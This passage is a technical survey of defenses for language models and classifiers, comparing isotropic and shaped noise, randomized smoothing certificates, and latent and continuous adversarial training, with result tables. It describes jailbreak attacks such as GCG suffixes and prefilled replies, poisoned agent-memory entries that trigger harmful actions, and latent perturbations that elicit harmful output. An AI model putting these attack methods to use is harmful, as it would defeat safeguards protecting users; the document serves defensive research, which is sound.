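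None of these noises tests whether uneven geometry weakens the defense, because none of them uses the covariance of the embeddings. Orthogonal noise omits one direction out of 5,120, or about 0.02 percent of the energy, so it should behave almost exactly like isotropic noise, and it did. Hard noise lies along a different line for each token. Soft noise comes closest to a shaped perturbation, but its shape depends on a single token's coordinates, not on how tokens differ from one another. Despite its name, it hardly follows the direction of the embedding e. If the coordinates of e are spread roughly like Gaussian samples, only about 2 percent of the noise's length lies along e.

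Soft noise needed about the same total length as isotropic noise, so shaping the noise by coordinate may have made little difference to the attack. It is more useful to compare how well each type of noise preserves the model's ordinary abilities at the same level of protection. As measured by AlpacaEval, hard noise preserved them better when defending against PAIR, and soft noise did when defending against RS, so the better choice depended on the attack even within this one study.

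### Removing a direction from the space

A defender can also make the representation space more even instead of changing the noise. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, did this for text classifiers, such as a BERT model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The attacks replace words with synonyms or introduce typos until the classifier changes its answer. These attacks are not jailbreaks, since the classifier does not refuse requests.

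Their module, PuRe, works on the last layer. Let X be a matrix with one row for each token of the text, and let v₁ be the direction of length 1 along which the rows have the largest total squared length. PuRe replaces X with

X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ,

which removes each token's component along v₁. It computes a new v₁ for every text. An attention step without any trainable weights and a plain average then combine the remaining token vectors into one, which goes to the classifier. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model with the module in place and without adversarial examples.

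The PuRe paper calls v₁ the top principal component, but the formula does not subtract the mean first, so a large common offset can almost entirely determine v₁. For the four points used earlier to define covariance, (14, 9), (6, 1), (11, 4) and (9, 6), v₁ lies within 2 degrees of the mean's direction. The points differ most along the diagonal, about 17 degrees from v₁. When token embeddings are distributed like these points, PuRe mostly removes what the tokens of a text have in common and leaves much of the variation between them.

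The table gives the accuracy of BERT-base before and during attacks by TextFooler, which ranks the words in a text by importance and replaces them with synonyms.

| Test set | Before attack, standard | Before attack, PuRe | Under attack, standard | Under attack, PuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 92.1% | 90.9% | 6.3% | 30.4% |
| MR (film reviews) | 85.6% | 85.6% | 5.4% | 25.9% |
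| CR (customer reviews) | 92.3% | 88.8% | 4.0% | 37.2% |
| SUBJ (opinion or fact) | 97.4% | 96.8% | 25.3% | 67.9% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 84.4% | 82.2% | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| SICK (entailment) | 86.9% | 84.3% | 20.8% | 38.7% |
| SIQA (social questions) | 61.5% | 59.6% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| CSQA (commonsense questions) | 57.2% | 56.0% | 3.3% | 7.6% |

On SST2, the best of nine other defenses kept 18.1 percent accuracy under attack. One of the nine did better than PuRe on MRPC, with 22.0 percent, but its accuracy before the attack was only 73.0 percent. PuRe adds only about 20 percent to training time and 10 percent to running time. Even with PuRe, most classifiers are still wrong on most attacked texts, and the attacks date from 2021 or earlier.

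### Whether isotropy explains the gain

Wang and colleagues argue that an even space has fewer weak spots for an attacker to find. Their control experiments support this only in part. Removing the direction v₁ helps, but most of the benefit appears only in combination with a special attention step that was not designed to make the space more even. On SST2, accuracy under TextFooler was 6.3 percent with neither, 10.3 percent with the removal alone, 16.1 percent with the attention step alone, and 30.4 percent with both. On MRPC, too, the attention step alone did more than the removal alone (12.4 against 7.8 percent).

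Randomness accounts for another part of PuRe's robustness. PuRe normally approximates v₁ with a fast method that starts from random vectors. An exact calculation should remove that direction at least as well, but it lowered accuracy under attack from 30.4 to 24.5 percent on SST2 and from 17.2 to 3.9 percent on MRPC, where the standard model scored 2.3 percent. The MRPC drop is harder to interpret because the exact version was also less accurate before the attack (75.8 against 82.2 percent) and may have trained badly.

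Wang and colleagues suggest that unpredictable answers make attacks harder to construct, and Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) based a defense on that effect in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*. TextFooler and similar attacks estimate a word's importance by deleting it and recording how far the score of the correct label falls. Hoang and colleagues add isotropic Gaussian noise before every layer, which distorts these estimates and makes the attacker target the wrong words. For BERT on news articles, the defense raised accuracy under TextFooler from 36.8 to 50.1 percent and lowered accuracy without an attack by half a percentage point. The average attack needed 701 queries instead of 317.

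AdvFooler adds noise but does not take a vote. Hoang and colleagues assume that weak noise leaves the average prediction unchanged, so a text that fools the original model still fools the noisy one. The noise protects the model by disrupting the attacker's search for such a text, and an attacker who repeats each query and averages the answers can recover much of what the noise hides. AdvFooler also shows that noise of equal strength in every direction can help, even though it is not fitted to the geometry. But when Wang and colleagues tested AdvFooler on SST2, accuracy under attack rose only from 6.3 to 11.6 percent, so randomness alone is unlikely to explain PuRe's much larger gain on that dataset.

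The isotropy measurements are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Wang and colleagues estimated anisotropy at 0.129 in the last layer of the standard fine-tuned BERT. In the model trained with PuRe, it was 0.002 just before the removal and 0.008 just after. Training with the module had therefore already made the representations more isotropic, and the removal did not reduce anisotropy further. The similarity between tokens of the same sentence rose from 0.592 to 0.895 with the removal. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of richer sentence representations, but it also means that each sentence's tokens ended up in a narrow cone.

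A low average cosine across sentences does not rule out an uneven space either, as the earlier example of points on a single line showed. If the embeddings of positive reviews all pointed one way and those of negative reviews the opposite way, a two-way classifier would separate them easily and could withstand small changes of wording, but the space would be highly anisotropic.

PuRe also worked less well on a decoder. For Qwen2.5 on SST2, removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7 to 9.1 percent but did not help against the other two attacks. Removing three directions raised it to 13.2 percent and removing five to 13.7, but removing five also lowered accuracy without an attack by almost six points. Wang and colleagues link this to Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that several coordinates dominate in GPT-2 but only one does in BERT. All the models tested with PuRe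 had fewer than a billion parameters. A stronger test of the isotropy explanation would remove a random direction, or only the mean, while keeping the attention step and the randomized linear algebra the same.

### A radius in embedding space

Neither RESTA nor PuRe offers a guarantee. Randomized smoothing could in principle provide one for a classifier that labels prompts harmful or harmless, because the theorem by Cohen and colleagues applies to any function of a continuous input, including a list of token embeddings. The guarantee would hold only within a certain radius, so it would cover an attacker's word changes only if they moved the embeddings by less than that radius.

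*LLaCO* (2026) measured the cosines between input embeddings in eight models, most with about 8 billion parameters. In every model, at least 94.8 percent of token pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, so the embeddings of unrelated tokens are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between a token and its nearest neighbor averaged 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model. Two vectors of length ℓ with cosine c are ℓ√(2 − 2c) apart. With ℓ = 1.08, replacing a token with an unrelated one moves the embedding by about 1.5, and replacing it with its nearest neighbor moves it by 1.1 to 1.3.

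These distances are far larger than isotropic noise can certify at the levels RESTA used. At σ = 0.04, even if 100,000 noisy copies all produced the same answer, the certified radius would be only about 0.15. Covering one swap at a distance of 1.1 would require a σ of nearly 0.3. In 5,120 dimensions, the noise vector would then have a length of about 20, or 19 times that of the embedding, and a language model would be unlikely to interpret the noisy embedding correctly.

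*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar gap for a different kind of certificate, which covers changes up to a certain size in each coordinate. The certified radii for BERT-tiny were 0.001 to 0.002. By the same measure, the closest pair among the model's 30,522 tokens was 0.030 apart, and the median distance to a nearest neighbor was 0.106. The certificate is meant for attackers who can alter the embeddings directly, and it does not cover replacing even one word.

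The number of word changes a larger radius would cover depends on which words change and how. The theorem treats all the embeddings in a prompt as one long vector, so k swaps of distance D add up to D√k, and covering four swaps takes twice the radius needed for one. A radius of 2.2 would cover four swaps at a distance of 1.09 each, but only two at 1.53. Inserting one word near the start of a 50-token prompt would take a much larger radius, because it shifts nearly every later token by one position, which amounts to a distance of about 11.

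The certified ball consists almost entirely of points that no text can produce. *MixAT* (2025) notes that perturbed embeddings generally match no token. Jain and colleagues added random noise to the embedding of each token in the vocabulary of three LLaMA-2 models, then looked for the token embedding nearest to the result. Even at high noise levels, no more than 0.4 percent of tokens ended up closest to a different token's embedding.

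This happens because the embeddings have many dimensions. To bring an embedding closer to another token than to its own, the noise must move it more than D/2 along the line between them, where D is the distance between the two tokens. But the noise along any single line has a standard deviation of only σ. At σ = 0.04 and D = 1.09, the move would have to be more than 13 standard deviations. RESTA's isotropic noise can therefore be more than twice as long as an embedding and still leave it closest to the original token. The noise disrupts attacks by moving tokens away from every real embedding rather than by turning them into other tokens.

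*PerturbScore* (2023) matches word changes to embedding perturbations by their effect on the model instead of their distance. For a given word change, the method gradually enlarges a ball around the embeddings and searches each ball for the most disruptive perturbation, until the output changes as much as it did with the new words. The radius of that last ball is treated as equivalent to the word change. Because the search picks the worst direction, this radius can be much smaller than the distance the new words move the embeddings, and it has to be found separately for each model and text.

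In one respect, input embeddings suit shaped noise better than later layers do. If an attacker replaced a random token with another random token, the difference would have covariance 2Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the embeddings, so attacks and data would vary along the same directions. A real attacker chooses tokens deliberately, which weakens the match. The embeddings are also nearly perpendicular to each other, which limits how uneven the space can be. Given the shares of small cosines in *LLaCO*, the average squared cosine in each model is at most about 0.012, so the embedding directions spread over the equivalent of at least 80 equally used dimensions. This rules out the extreme case of 40 dominant directions, but the embeddings could still be spread very unevenly across several thousand dimensions.

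### Certificates counted in words

Most certified defenses for text randomize the words themselves and don't rely on distances between embeddings. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) argues that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for discrete text, and it hides random tokens from the model's attention instead. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) masks a random share of the words, takes the majority answer over many masks, and certifies that replacing up to a given number of words cannot change that answer.

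The guarantee depends on the chance that the mask hides every word the attacker changed, because the model then receives the same input as before the attack. Let Δ be the chance that at least one changed word remains visible. In the most cautious version, the answer is guaranteed not to change if the leading label's share of the votes exceeds one half by more than Δ. Suppose an attacker replaces 2 words out of 20. If each mask hides 18 words, it hides both replacements 81 percent of the time, so Δ is about 0.19 and the leading label needs roughly 70 percent of the votes. If each mask hides only 10 words, Δ is 0.76, and even a unanimous vote would not guarantee the answer.

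The uneven geometry of the embeddings does not affect this calculation, and the replacement words can be anything. However, the model must classify texts with most of their words missing, so Zhang and colleagues have the language model fill in the blanks first, or delete them when there are too many. With Alpaca and 5 percent of the words changed, this raised certified accuracy over an earlier masking method by 11.5 percent on film reviews and 26.3 percent on news articles. Accuracy under an actual attack, TextBugger, rose from 45.0 to 55.5 percent on the reviews and from 50.5 to 66.0 percent on the news.

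Other methods replace words with synonyms instead of masking them, but their certificates assume that the attacker uses the same list of synonyms as the defense. Masking does not require such a list, but its guarantee covers only replacements that keep the text the same length. It therefore does not cover a jailbreak suffix added to the end of a prompt unless the defender has reserved blank positions for it.

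## Direct comparisons of equal and shaped noise

A direct test compares equal and shaped noise on the same model, with the same data and the same measure of success. The trials of RESTA and AdvFooler do not make this comparison. Most direct tests come from image recognition. Niazi and colleagues, who fit the noise to each input's 500 nearest neighbors, report some of the widest gaps between the two.

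### Noise shaped by an image's neighbors

Niazi and colleagues measured certified accuracy, here the share of test cases that a smoothed model gets right with a certified radius above zero. One model classified faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as smiling or not. Another labeled every pixel of a face by part, such as hair, lip or eye. A third classified ImageNet photographs, with noise added to a sparse list of concepts extracted from each photograph instead of to its pixels.

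| σ | Smiles, equal | Smiles, shaped | Face pixels, equal | Face pixels, shaped | ImageNet concepts, equal | ImageNet concepts, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 92% | 92.8% | 94.7% | 64.0% | 68.1% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% | 90.5% | 94.0% | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% | 26.9% | 84.3% | 0% | 63.8% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% | 27.0% | 67.8% | 0% | 47.2% |

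The two kinds of noise gave similar accuracy at σ = 0.02, but at σ = 0.5 shaped noise did far better on all three tasks. Smile detection kept 45 percent accuracy under strong equal noise because of the collapse to "no smile" described earlier, since that answer is correct for faces that are not smiling.

The protocol put equal noise at a disadvantage because Niazi and colleagues added noise only at test time, without retraining any model, whereas Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. A classifier without that training handles shaped noise better, since shaped noise changes a face in ways that faces normally differ, such as skin tone or mouth shape.

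### Equal σ, unequal length

The same σ also gives very different amounts of noise in the two methods. For equal noise, σ is the standard deviation of every pixel value, while for shaped noise it multiplies the neighbors' existing spread. At σ = 0.5 on CelebA, equal noise had a typical length of 194 and shaped noise 30.

In an appendix, Niazi and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of shape by adding two kinds of noise with the same typical length as the shaped noise. One was spread equally over all 150,528 pixel values, and the other equally over only the 500 or so directions in which the neighbors differ.

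| σ | Equal, original length | Equal, matched length | Equal within the local directions | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2.00 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

At σ = 0.5, giving both kinds of noise the same length closes 35 points of the 46-point gap between equal and shaped noise. Confining the noise to the local directions accounts for another 9 points, and fitting its strength to the variance in each direction accounts for the last 2. At σ = 1, confinement has the largest effect, at 35 points, compared with 4 for fitting the strengths. The test used 100 faces, so the differences of 2 and 4 points represent two and four faces. Shaped noise was ahead at every setting from σ = 0.4 upward, so the advantage from fitting the strengths is probably real, but it is small.

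The ImageNet comparison has no version with noise of matched length, but a rough estimate is possible. In one example at σ = 1, equal noise moved the list of concepts by 90.3 and shaped noise moved it by 5.2. If that ratio is typical, shaped noise at σ = 0.5 is about as long as equal noise at σ = 0.03, where equal noise certified between 64 and 67 percent. The gap between 63.8 percent and zero may come entirely from the length of the noise. The same calculation for CelebA predicts between 72 and 87 percent for equal noise of matched length, and the actual result was 80 percent.

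Equal and shaped noise of the same length still certify very different regions. With the 100 noisy copies used here, even a unanimous vote certifies only about 1.5 standard deviations. If noise of length 30 covers all the pixel values, its standard deviation is 0.08 in each direction, and the certificate reaches at most 0.12 in every direction. If it covers 500 directions equally, its standard deviation is 1.35 in each, and the certificate reaches about 2.0 within those directions but does not extend into the remaining 150,000. Neither region contains the other, so neither certificate is superior in the sense that Eiras and colleagues use.

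Niazi and colleagues can give up those other directions because they target natural variation, such as a lesion that looks slightly larger on an X-ray, and they accept that equal noise suits adversarial perturbations. Even for natural variation, the benefit shrank when the test data differed from the training data. They trained the smile classifier and measured the neighbors only on faces without a certain attribute, then tested on faces with it. The method still certified many faces, but fewer than before. Some of the clearest losses were for eyeglasses and high cheekbones.

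In a caption-retrieval test, shaped noise preserved CLIP's accuracy but did not make the model harder to mislead. CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space, had to find the right caption for an image among decoys, some of which substituted words such as "weapon" or "minefield." Without noise, it ranked a decoy first for 23.0 percent of the images, compared with 22.8 percent with shaped noise at σ = 0.1 and 33.0 percent with equal noise. It ranked the correct caption first for 41.3 percent without noise, 41.5 percent with shaped noise, and 3.1 percent with equal noise.

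### A separate noise level for every pixel

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives each pixel its own noise strength and average shift. It offers three ways to choose these values, two of which use neural networks. Its theorem converts existing certificates for equal noise into certificates for unequal noise. The conversion also applies to Laplace and uniform distributions and to other measures of a perturbation's size. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the paper reports improvements of up to 182.6 percent in certified accuracy at large radii.

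The 182.6 percent improvement is relative and is the best case. It would raise a certified accuracy of 20 percent to about 57 percent, and certified accuracy at large radii is usually low to begin with. Hong and Hong had found that the pixel with the least noise limits the largest certified ball, so Hong and colleagues distinguish the radius of that ball from the full certified region.

Noise levels set separately for each coordinate cannot match every kind of unevenness. In a language model, they could match outlier dimensions, which lie along single coordinates. But in the four-point example used earlier to define covariance, both coordinates have a variance of 8.5, so they would get equal noise, even though the cloud is four times as wide along one diagonal as along the other. Matching that shape requires a full covariance matrix. Hong and colleagues' theorem allows one, but for an ImageNet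 photograph the matrix would have about 23 billion entries, so they used independent noise for each pixel.

### Noise fitted to a known disturbance

Noise can also be shaped to match the disturbance a model should withstand, rather than the covariance of ordinary data. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) ran a small image classifier on clean and altered versions of the same pictures of clothing, then computed the covariance of the differences between the two sets of hidden states at the second layer. They added noise with that covariance at the same layer, froze the layers up to that point, and retrained the rest on clean pictures.

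The comparison is fairer than one at equal σ because every kind of noise had the same total variance. Full noise uses the whole covariance matrix, while diagonal noise keeps each coordinate's variance but drops the correlations. AutoPGD and FGM are adversarial attacks that use the classifier's gradients, and Square is an attack that uses only its outputs. The table gives accuracy on altered images, averaged over ten runs.

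| Disturbance | Full | Diagonal | Equal | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD attack | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| FGM attack | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Brightness | 84% | 61% | 44% | 57% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

For rotation and blur, equal noise gave little or no improvement over no noise, while full noise roughly doubled the accuracy. Diagonal noise, which is set separately for each coordinate, did not help either, so the benefit of full noise came from the correlations between coordinates. The advantage also depended on the layer. Against AutoPGD at a moderate strength, full noise at the second layer gave 54 percent accuracy and equal noise gave 26 percent. At the first layer, full noise gave 49 percent, equal noise 50 percent, and diagonal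 noise 56 percent.

Preble and colleagues got these results with noise fitted to the same disturbance they tested, usually at the same strength. When they fitted the noise to one natural change and tested it on another, most of the benefit disappeared. For example, noise fitted to rotation did little against blur. The exceptions were pairs of related changes, such as two kinds of pixel noise, or brightness and artificial snow.

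Noise fitted to any one of the study's three gradient-based adversarial attacks worked about equally well against all three. Noise fitted to the Square attack was clearly less effective against strong gradient-based attacks.

Noise fitted to pictures with random Gaussian pixel noise also worked well, even though the fitting used no knowledge of an attack. Against AutoPGD at low strength, it gave 69 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for noise fitted to AutoPGD itself. At high strength, it gave 33 percent, compared with 25 percent. A possible reason is that a gradient-based attack exploits the same directions in which the early layers amplify random noise. Weak equal noise with covariance σ²I at the input has a covariance of about σ²JJᵀ at a hidden layer, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between, so the noise is amplified in some directions and weakened in others.

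By the same reasoning, noise that is equal in all directions when added to a language model's input embeddings becomes unequal after the first layers, with a shape that depends on how sensitive the model is to each direction. RESTA's isotropic noise is therefore equal only at the input, and it is typically too large for the derivative to predict its later shape.

### An ablation in a defense of agent memory

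*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares types of noise in a language-model agent that answers questions about hospital records. The agent stores past questions with their solutions and retrieves the entries whose embeddings are similar to the new question's. An attacker plants a poisoned entry that triggers a harmful action when retrieved. The defense, DREAM, adds weak noise to every stored embedding, scores how well each one withstands it, and gradually reduces the weight of entries with low scores. DREAM uses the noise to look for suspicious entries, without votes or certificates.

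| Noise | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | 2.1% | 85.0% |
| Anisotropic Gaussian | 2.1% | 81.3% |
| Gaussian in some coordinates only | 2.1% | 77.5% |
| Uniform | 2.1% | 77.0% |

Liu and colleagues matched the average energy of the four types of noise and concluded that isotropic noise offers the best balance. Some noise was essential, since the attack succeeded 99.5 percent of the time without it. But the evidence for one shape over another is weak. The percentages are consistent with a test of 187 questions, so the difference between isotropic and anisotropic noise would be only seven questions. Liu and colleagues also give the general formula for anisotropic noise but not the covariance they used, and that covariance may have been unrelated to the geometry of the embeddings.

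Uniform noise is a useful control because it is also equally strong in every direction, yet it scored eight points below isotropic Gaussian noise and four below anisotropic noise. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, uniform and Gaussian noise of equal variance have nearly the same length and turn an embedding by nearly the same angle. DREAM's scores depend only on such angles, so most of the eight points probably come from something other than the type of noise.

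Changing only the strength of the isotropic noise, across ten settings, moved accuracy between 75.4 and 85.0 percent and did not change attack success. The table shows the highest of these accuracies, 85.0 percent. Anisotropic noise had an accuracy of 81.3 percent, which was higher than that of isotropic noise at eight of the ten strengths.

### The difficulty of estimating a covariance

Shaped noise needs a covariance estimate, and an estimate from too few samples can look uneven even when the true variances are equal. Suppose a cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions has a variance of 1 in every direction. With 8,192 independent samples, the estimated variances along the principal directions would range from about 0.09 to 2.9, by a standard result on random matrices. Noise shaped to that estimate would be strongly uneven too. With 165,000 samples, the range narrows to between 0.71 and 1.34.

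In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) used samples of about that size. Their study shows how useful a full covariance is in practice, although they did not add noise. They fitted detectors to the hidden states of six language models on safe examples only, then tested whether the detectors scored harmful material higher. One detector used Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix. Another used a mixture of several Gaussians, each with a diagonal covariance. The results below are AUROC values, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

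| Model | Full covariance | Diagonal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.756 | 0.780 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.892 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.843 | 0.925 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.901 | 0.861 |

The full covariance matrix and the mixture each did better on three models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the full covariance matrix did much worse, catching 42 percent of the harmful examples against 73 percent for the mixture when both detectors allowed 5 percent false alarms. Modeling correlations may not explain this gap, because the mixture also had several centers and used standardized coordinates. Still, the full covariance matrix, with millions of estimated values, was not reliably better than a mixture that ignores correlations within each cloud.

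Detection is more sensitive to errors in the estimated covariance than shaped noise is. Mahalanobis distance divides by the estimated spread, so a small error in a direction with little variance can change the score greatly. Shaped noise multiplies by the spread, so the same error barely changes the noise. A bad estimate can make the noise fit the data poorly, but it can't make a certificate false, because the formula uses the covariance of the noise that the defender actually adds.

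Local covariances are much harder to estimate than a global one, and Chen and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable when clusters are small. They used 100 clusters for Qwen3-8B, or about 1,650 examples per cluster. Because the model has 4,096 coordinates, a covariance matrix estimated from so few examples would have zero variance in more than 2,400 directions, and noise shaped to it would not perturb those directions.

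Larger neighborhoods avoid this problem but mix examples that have less in common. Niazi and colleagues generally got the most stable results with 250 to 750 neighbors, and worse results with 128 or 1,000. Certifying one face with 500 neighbors took between 21 and 265 seconds, and the neighbor search took most of the time in the slowest runs. This is too slow for a chatbot to do on every prompt, which is another reason to measure one covariance in advance.

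However, a geometry measured in advance may not fit new text. One of Chen and colleagues' detectors measures distance from the centers of clusters of safe examples. They set it to flag 5 percent of familiar safe material, but on two unfamiliar harmless collections it flagged between 12 and 92 percent, depending on the model. Using labels for 1 percent of the harmful and the unfamiliar harmless examples reduced the rate to 4.1 percent or less. Shaped noise could have a similar problem. If its covariance came from the same familiar material, the noise could be too weak or too strong for users who write differently.

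### Natural variation, text attacks and internal access

Shaped noise is best supported for natural variation that a defender can sample beforehand. For a language model, the defender could collect pairs of prompts that differ only in spelling or dialect and fit the noise to the differences between their hidden states. The poor transfer between rotation and blur suggests that noise fitted to misspellings might give little protection against changes in dialect, so each kind of variation would need its own measurements.

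When an attacker can only write text, the relevant covariance is that of the changes the attack causes in the hidden states. The covariance of ordinary prompts is at best a substitute. A defender could run harmful requests with and without known jailbreaks and fit the noise to the differences, as Preble and colleagues did with images. Noise fitted to different gradient-based attacks performed similarly, which is encouraging, but those attacks all follow the gradients of one classifier. A gibberish suffix from GCG and a plausible story from PAIR may have much less in common, so noise fitted to one would need to be tested against the other.

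An attacker with direct access to the internal vectors can push wherever the noise is weakest. Equal noise is safer against such an attacker unless shaped noise raises the vote share enough to make up for its weakest direction. Adversarial training, which deliberately searches for harmful perturbations, may work better than either kind of noise. In the clothing experiments, a classifier trained on adversarial pictures kept 74 percent accuracy under a gradient-based attack, compared with 57 percent for full-covariance noise.

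## Trials of adversarial training on internal vectors

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for the most harmful perturbation of the hidden states, and continuous adversarial training (CAT) does the same for the input embeddings. Uneven geometry affects these methods differently from noise-based defenses because they search for the perturbation's direction instead of sampling it at random.

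### The search and the update

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, stated the LAT objective as a minimum over a maximum. In simplified notation, it is

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(hᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

Here hᵢ is the hidden state for training example i, δᵢ is the perturbation, and ε is the limit on its length. The loss L is high when the remaining layers make the desired answer yᵢ unlikely. The inner maximization finds the most harmful δᵢ with the weights θ fixed, and the outer minimization changes θ so that the model still gives yᵢ.

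This original version of latent adversarial training (LAT) is untargeted, because it searches only for changes to the internal vectors that prevent the desired answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted version, which searches for changes that produce a specific harmful reply. They found that untargeted LAT did about as well as the targeted version against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

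One round of targeted LAT begins by running a harmful prompt through the model up to the chosen layer. The search adds a perturbation δ to the hidden states of the prompt's tokens, and the remaining layers compute the probability of the harmful reply. The search then moves δ a short step along the gradient of that probability to make the reply more likely. If δ is now longer than ε, the search multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖ to return it to the surface of the ball. This method is called projected gradient descent. After several steps, training freezes δ and updates the weights to favor a refusal.

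Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used typical recent settings for Qwen3-8B in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 with a limit of 6, and alternated 16 search steps with 4 weight updates.

For CAT, Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, limit each token's perturbation to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε and then train the model to minimize the average of

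−α log [p(safe reply) / p(harmful reply)] − log p(ordinary reply).

The first term uses harmful prompts with perturbed embeddings, and the second uses ordinary prompts without perturbation. The weight α sets how much safety counts relative to usefulness.

Combining both kinds of training can work well against text attacks. In Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues used the combination to reduce the success rate of GCG, the gradient-based suffix attack, from 19.7 to 0.9 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for refusal training without perturbations. The success rate of attacks that supply the opening words of the reply fell from 48.8 to 6.8 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for refusal training alone. The combined training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8 to 61.3 percent.

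### A search that ignores the covariance

Uneven variance should matter less here than for random noise, because the adversarial search avoids the thousands of irrelevant directions that take up most of a random push. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. A small push δ raises the loss by about g·δ, so the best push within a ball of radius ε is εg/‖g‖, which raises it by about ε‖g‖. A random push of the same length in d dimensions typically changes the loss by only about ε‖g‖/√d, which is 64 times less when d = 4,096. Neither formula includes the covariance of the data.

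Experiments that hold the length of the push fixed support this. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pushes along 64 random directions produced harmful output 17 percent of the time. After two search steps from those directions, at the same length, the rate was 72 percent. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared random pushes with pushes that followed a single gradient. At the most vulnerable layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random pushes succeeded on 41 percent of harmful prompts and gradient-based ones on 82 percent. But in the base version of the model, the gradient gave no advantage (64 against 69 percent).

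Adversarial perturbations also have an advantage over random ones in training, though less consistently. Casper and colleagues compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with training on random perturbations of the same length. LAT produced all the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness for an image classifier, but for a text classifier it was ahead only among the more balanced trade-offs.

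The search can still miss sensitive directions, because the gradient is a poor guide on an activation plateau and 16 steps may be too few to reach the plateau's edge.

The shape of the limit also affects which direction the search finds. Suppose the earlier score, 0.1a + 3b, measures harmfulness, with variances of 100 along a and 0.1 along b. Within a ball of radius 1, the push that raises the score most is 0.03 along a and 1.00 along b. Within a Mahalanobis length of 1, it is 7.3 along a and 0.22 along b. Training with the ball therefore protects b, along which text hardly varies, while training with the Mahalanobis limit mostly protects a, along which text varies widely. Which is better depends on the directions in which an attacker's prompts can push the internal vectors.

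### One limit for very different vectors

A fixed limit on the length of a perturbation may suit one token but be far too small for another. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates and an ordinary token's values are all 1 or −1, so its hidden state has a length of 64. Suppose also that one token in 1,000 has a massive activation of 10,000 in a single coordinate. With a limit of 6, the search can turn the ordinary hidden state by about 5 degrees but the extreme one by only about 0.03 degrees.

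Scaling the limit by each coordinate's standard deviation makes the mismatch worse. The rare value gives the massive coordinate a standard deviation of about 316, versus 1 for the others. The search can then push that coordinate by up to 1,900, even at an ordinary token where its value is 1. This would rotate the token's hidden state by almost 90 degrees, and normalization would shrink its other coordinates about 30-fold, erasing most of the information the token carried. Scaling the limit by the length of each token's own hidden state avoids both problems.

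| Limit | Longest push | Largest turn, ordinary token | Largest turn, extreme token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 6 | 6 | 5° | 0.03° |
| Length 6 after dividing by each coordinate's standard deviation | 1,900 | almost 90° | 0.1° |
| 9.4% of the token's own length | 6 (ordinary), 940 (extreme) | 5° | 5° |

Missing the extreme token may do little harm in practice. It is often the first token, which the attacker usually does not control, and its normalized state barely depends on the rest of the prompt. If all the tokens share one limit on total perturbation, the gradient also steers the search toward perturbing other tokens.

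The effect of a perturbation of a given length depends on the layer and the model. Chen and colleagues perturbed layer 10 in three models, using a length of 1.5 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B but 15 for Qwen2.5-7B. Merzouk and colleagues used the same limit of 6 at the embeddings and at much later layers. The average embedding in Qwen3-8B has a length of about 1.4, so if the limit applies to each token separately, the adversarial search could replace any embedding with almost any other. At layer 30, where hidden states are usually much longer, a perturbation of the same length would have a smaller effect. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers, each with its own limit, usually worked better than perturbing one. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

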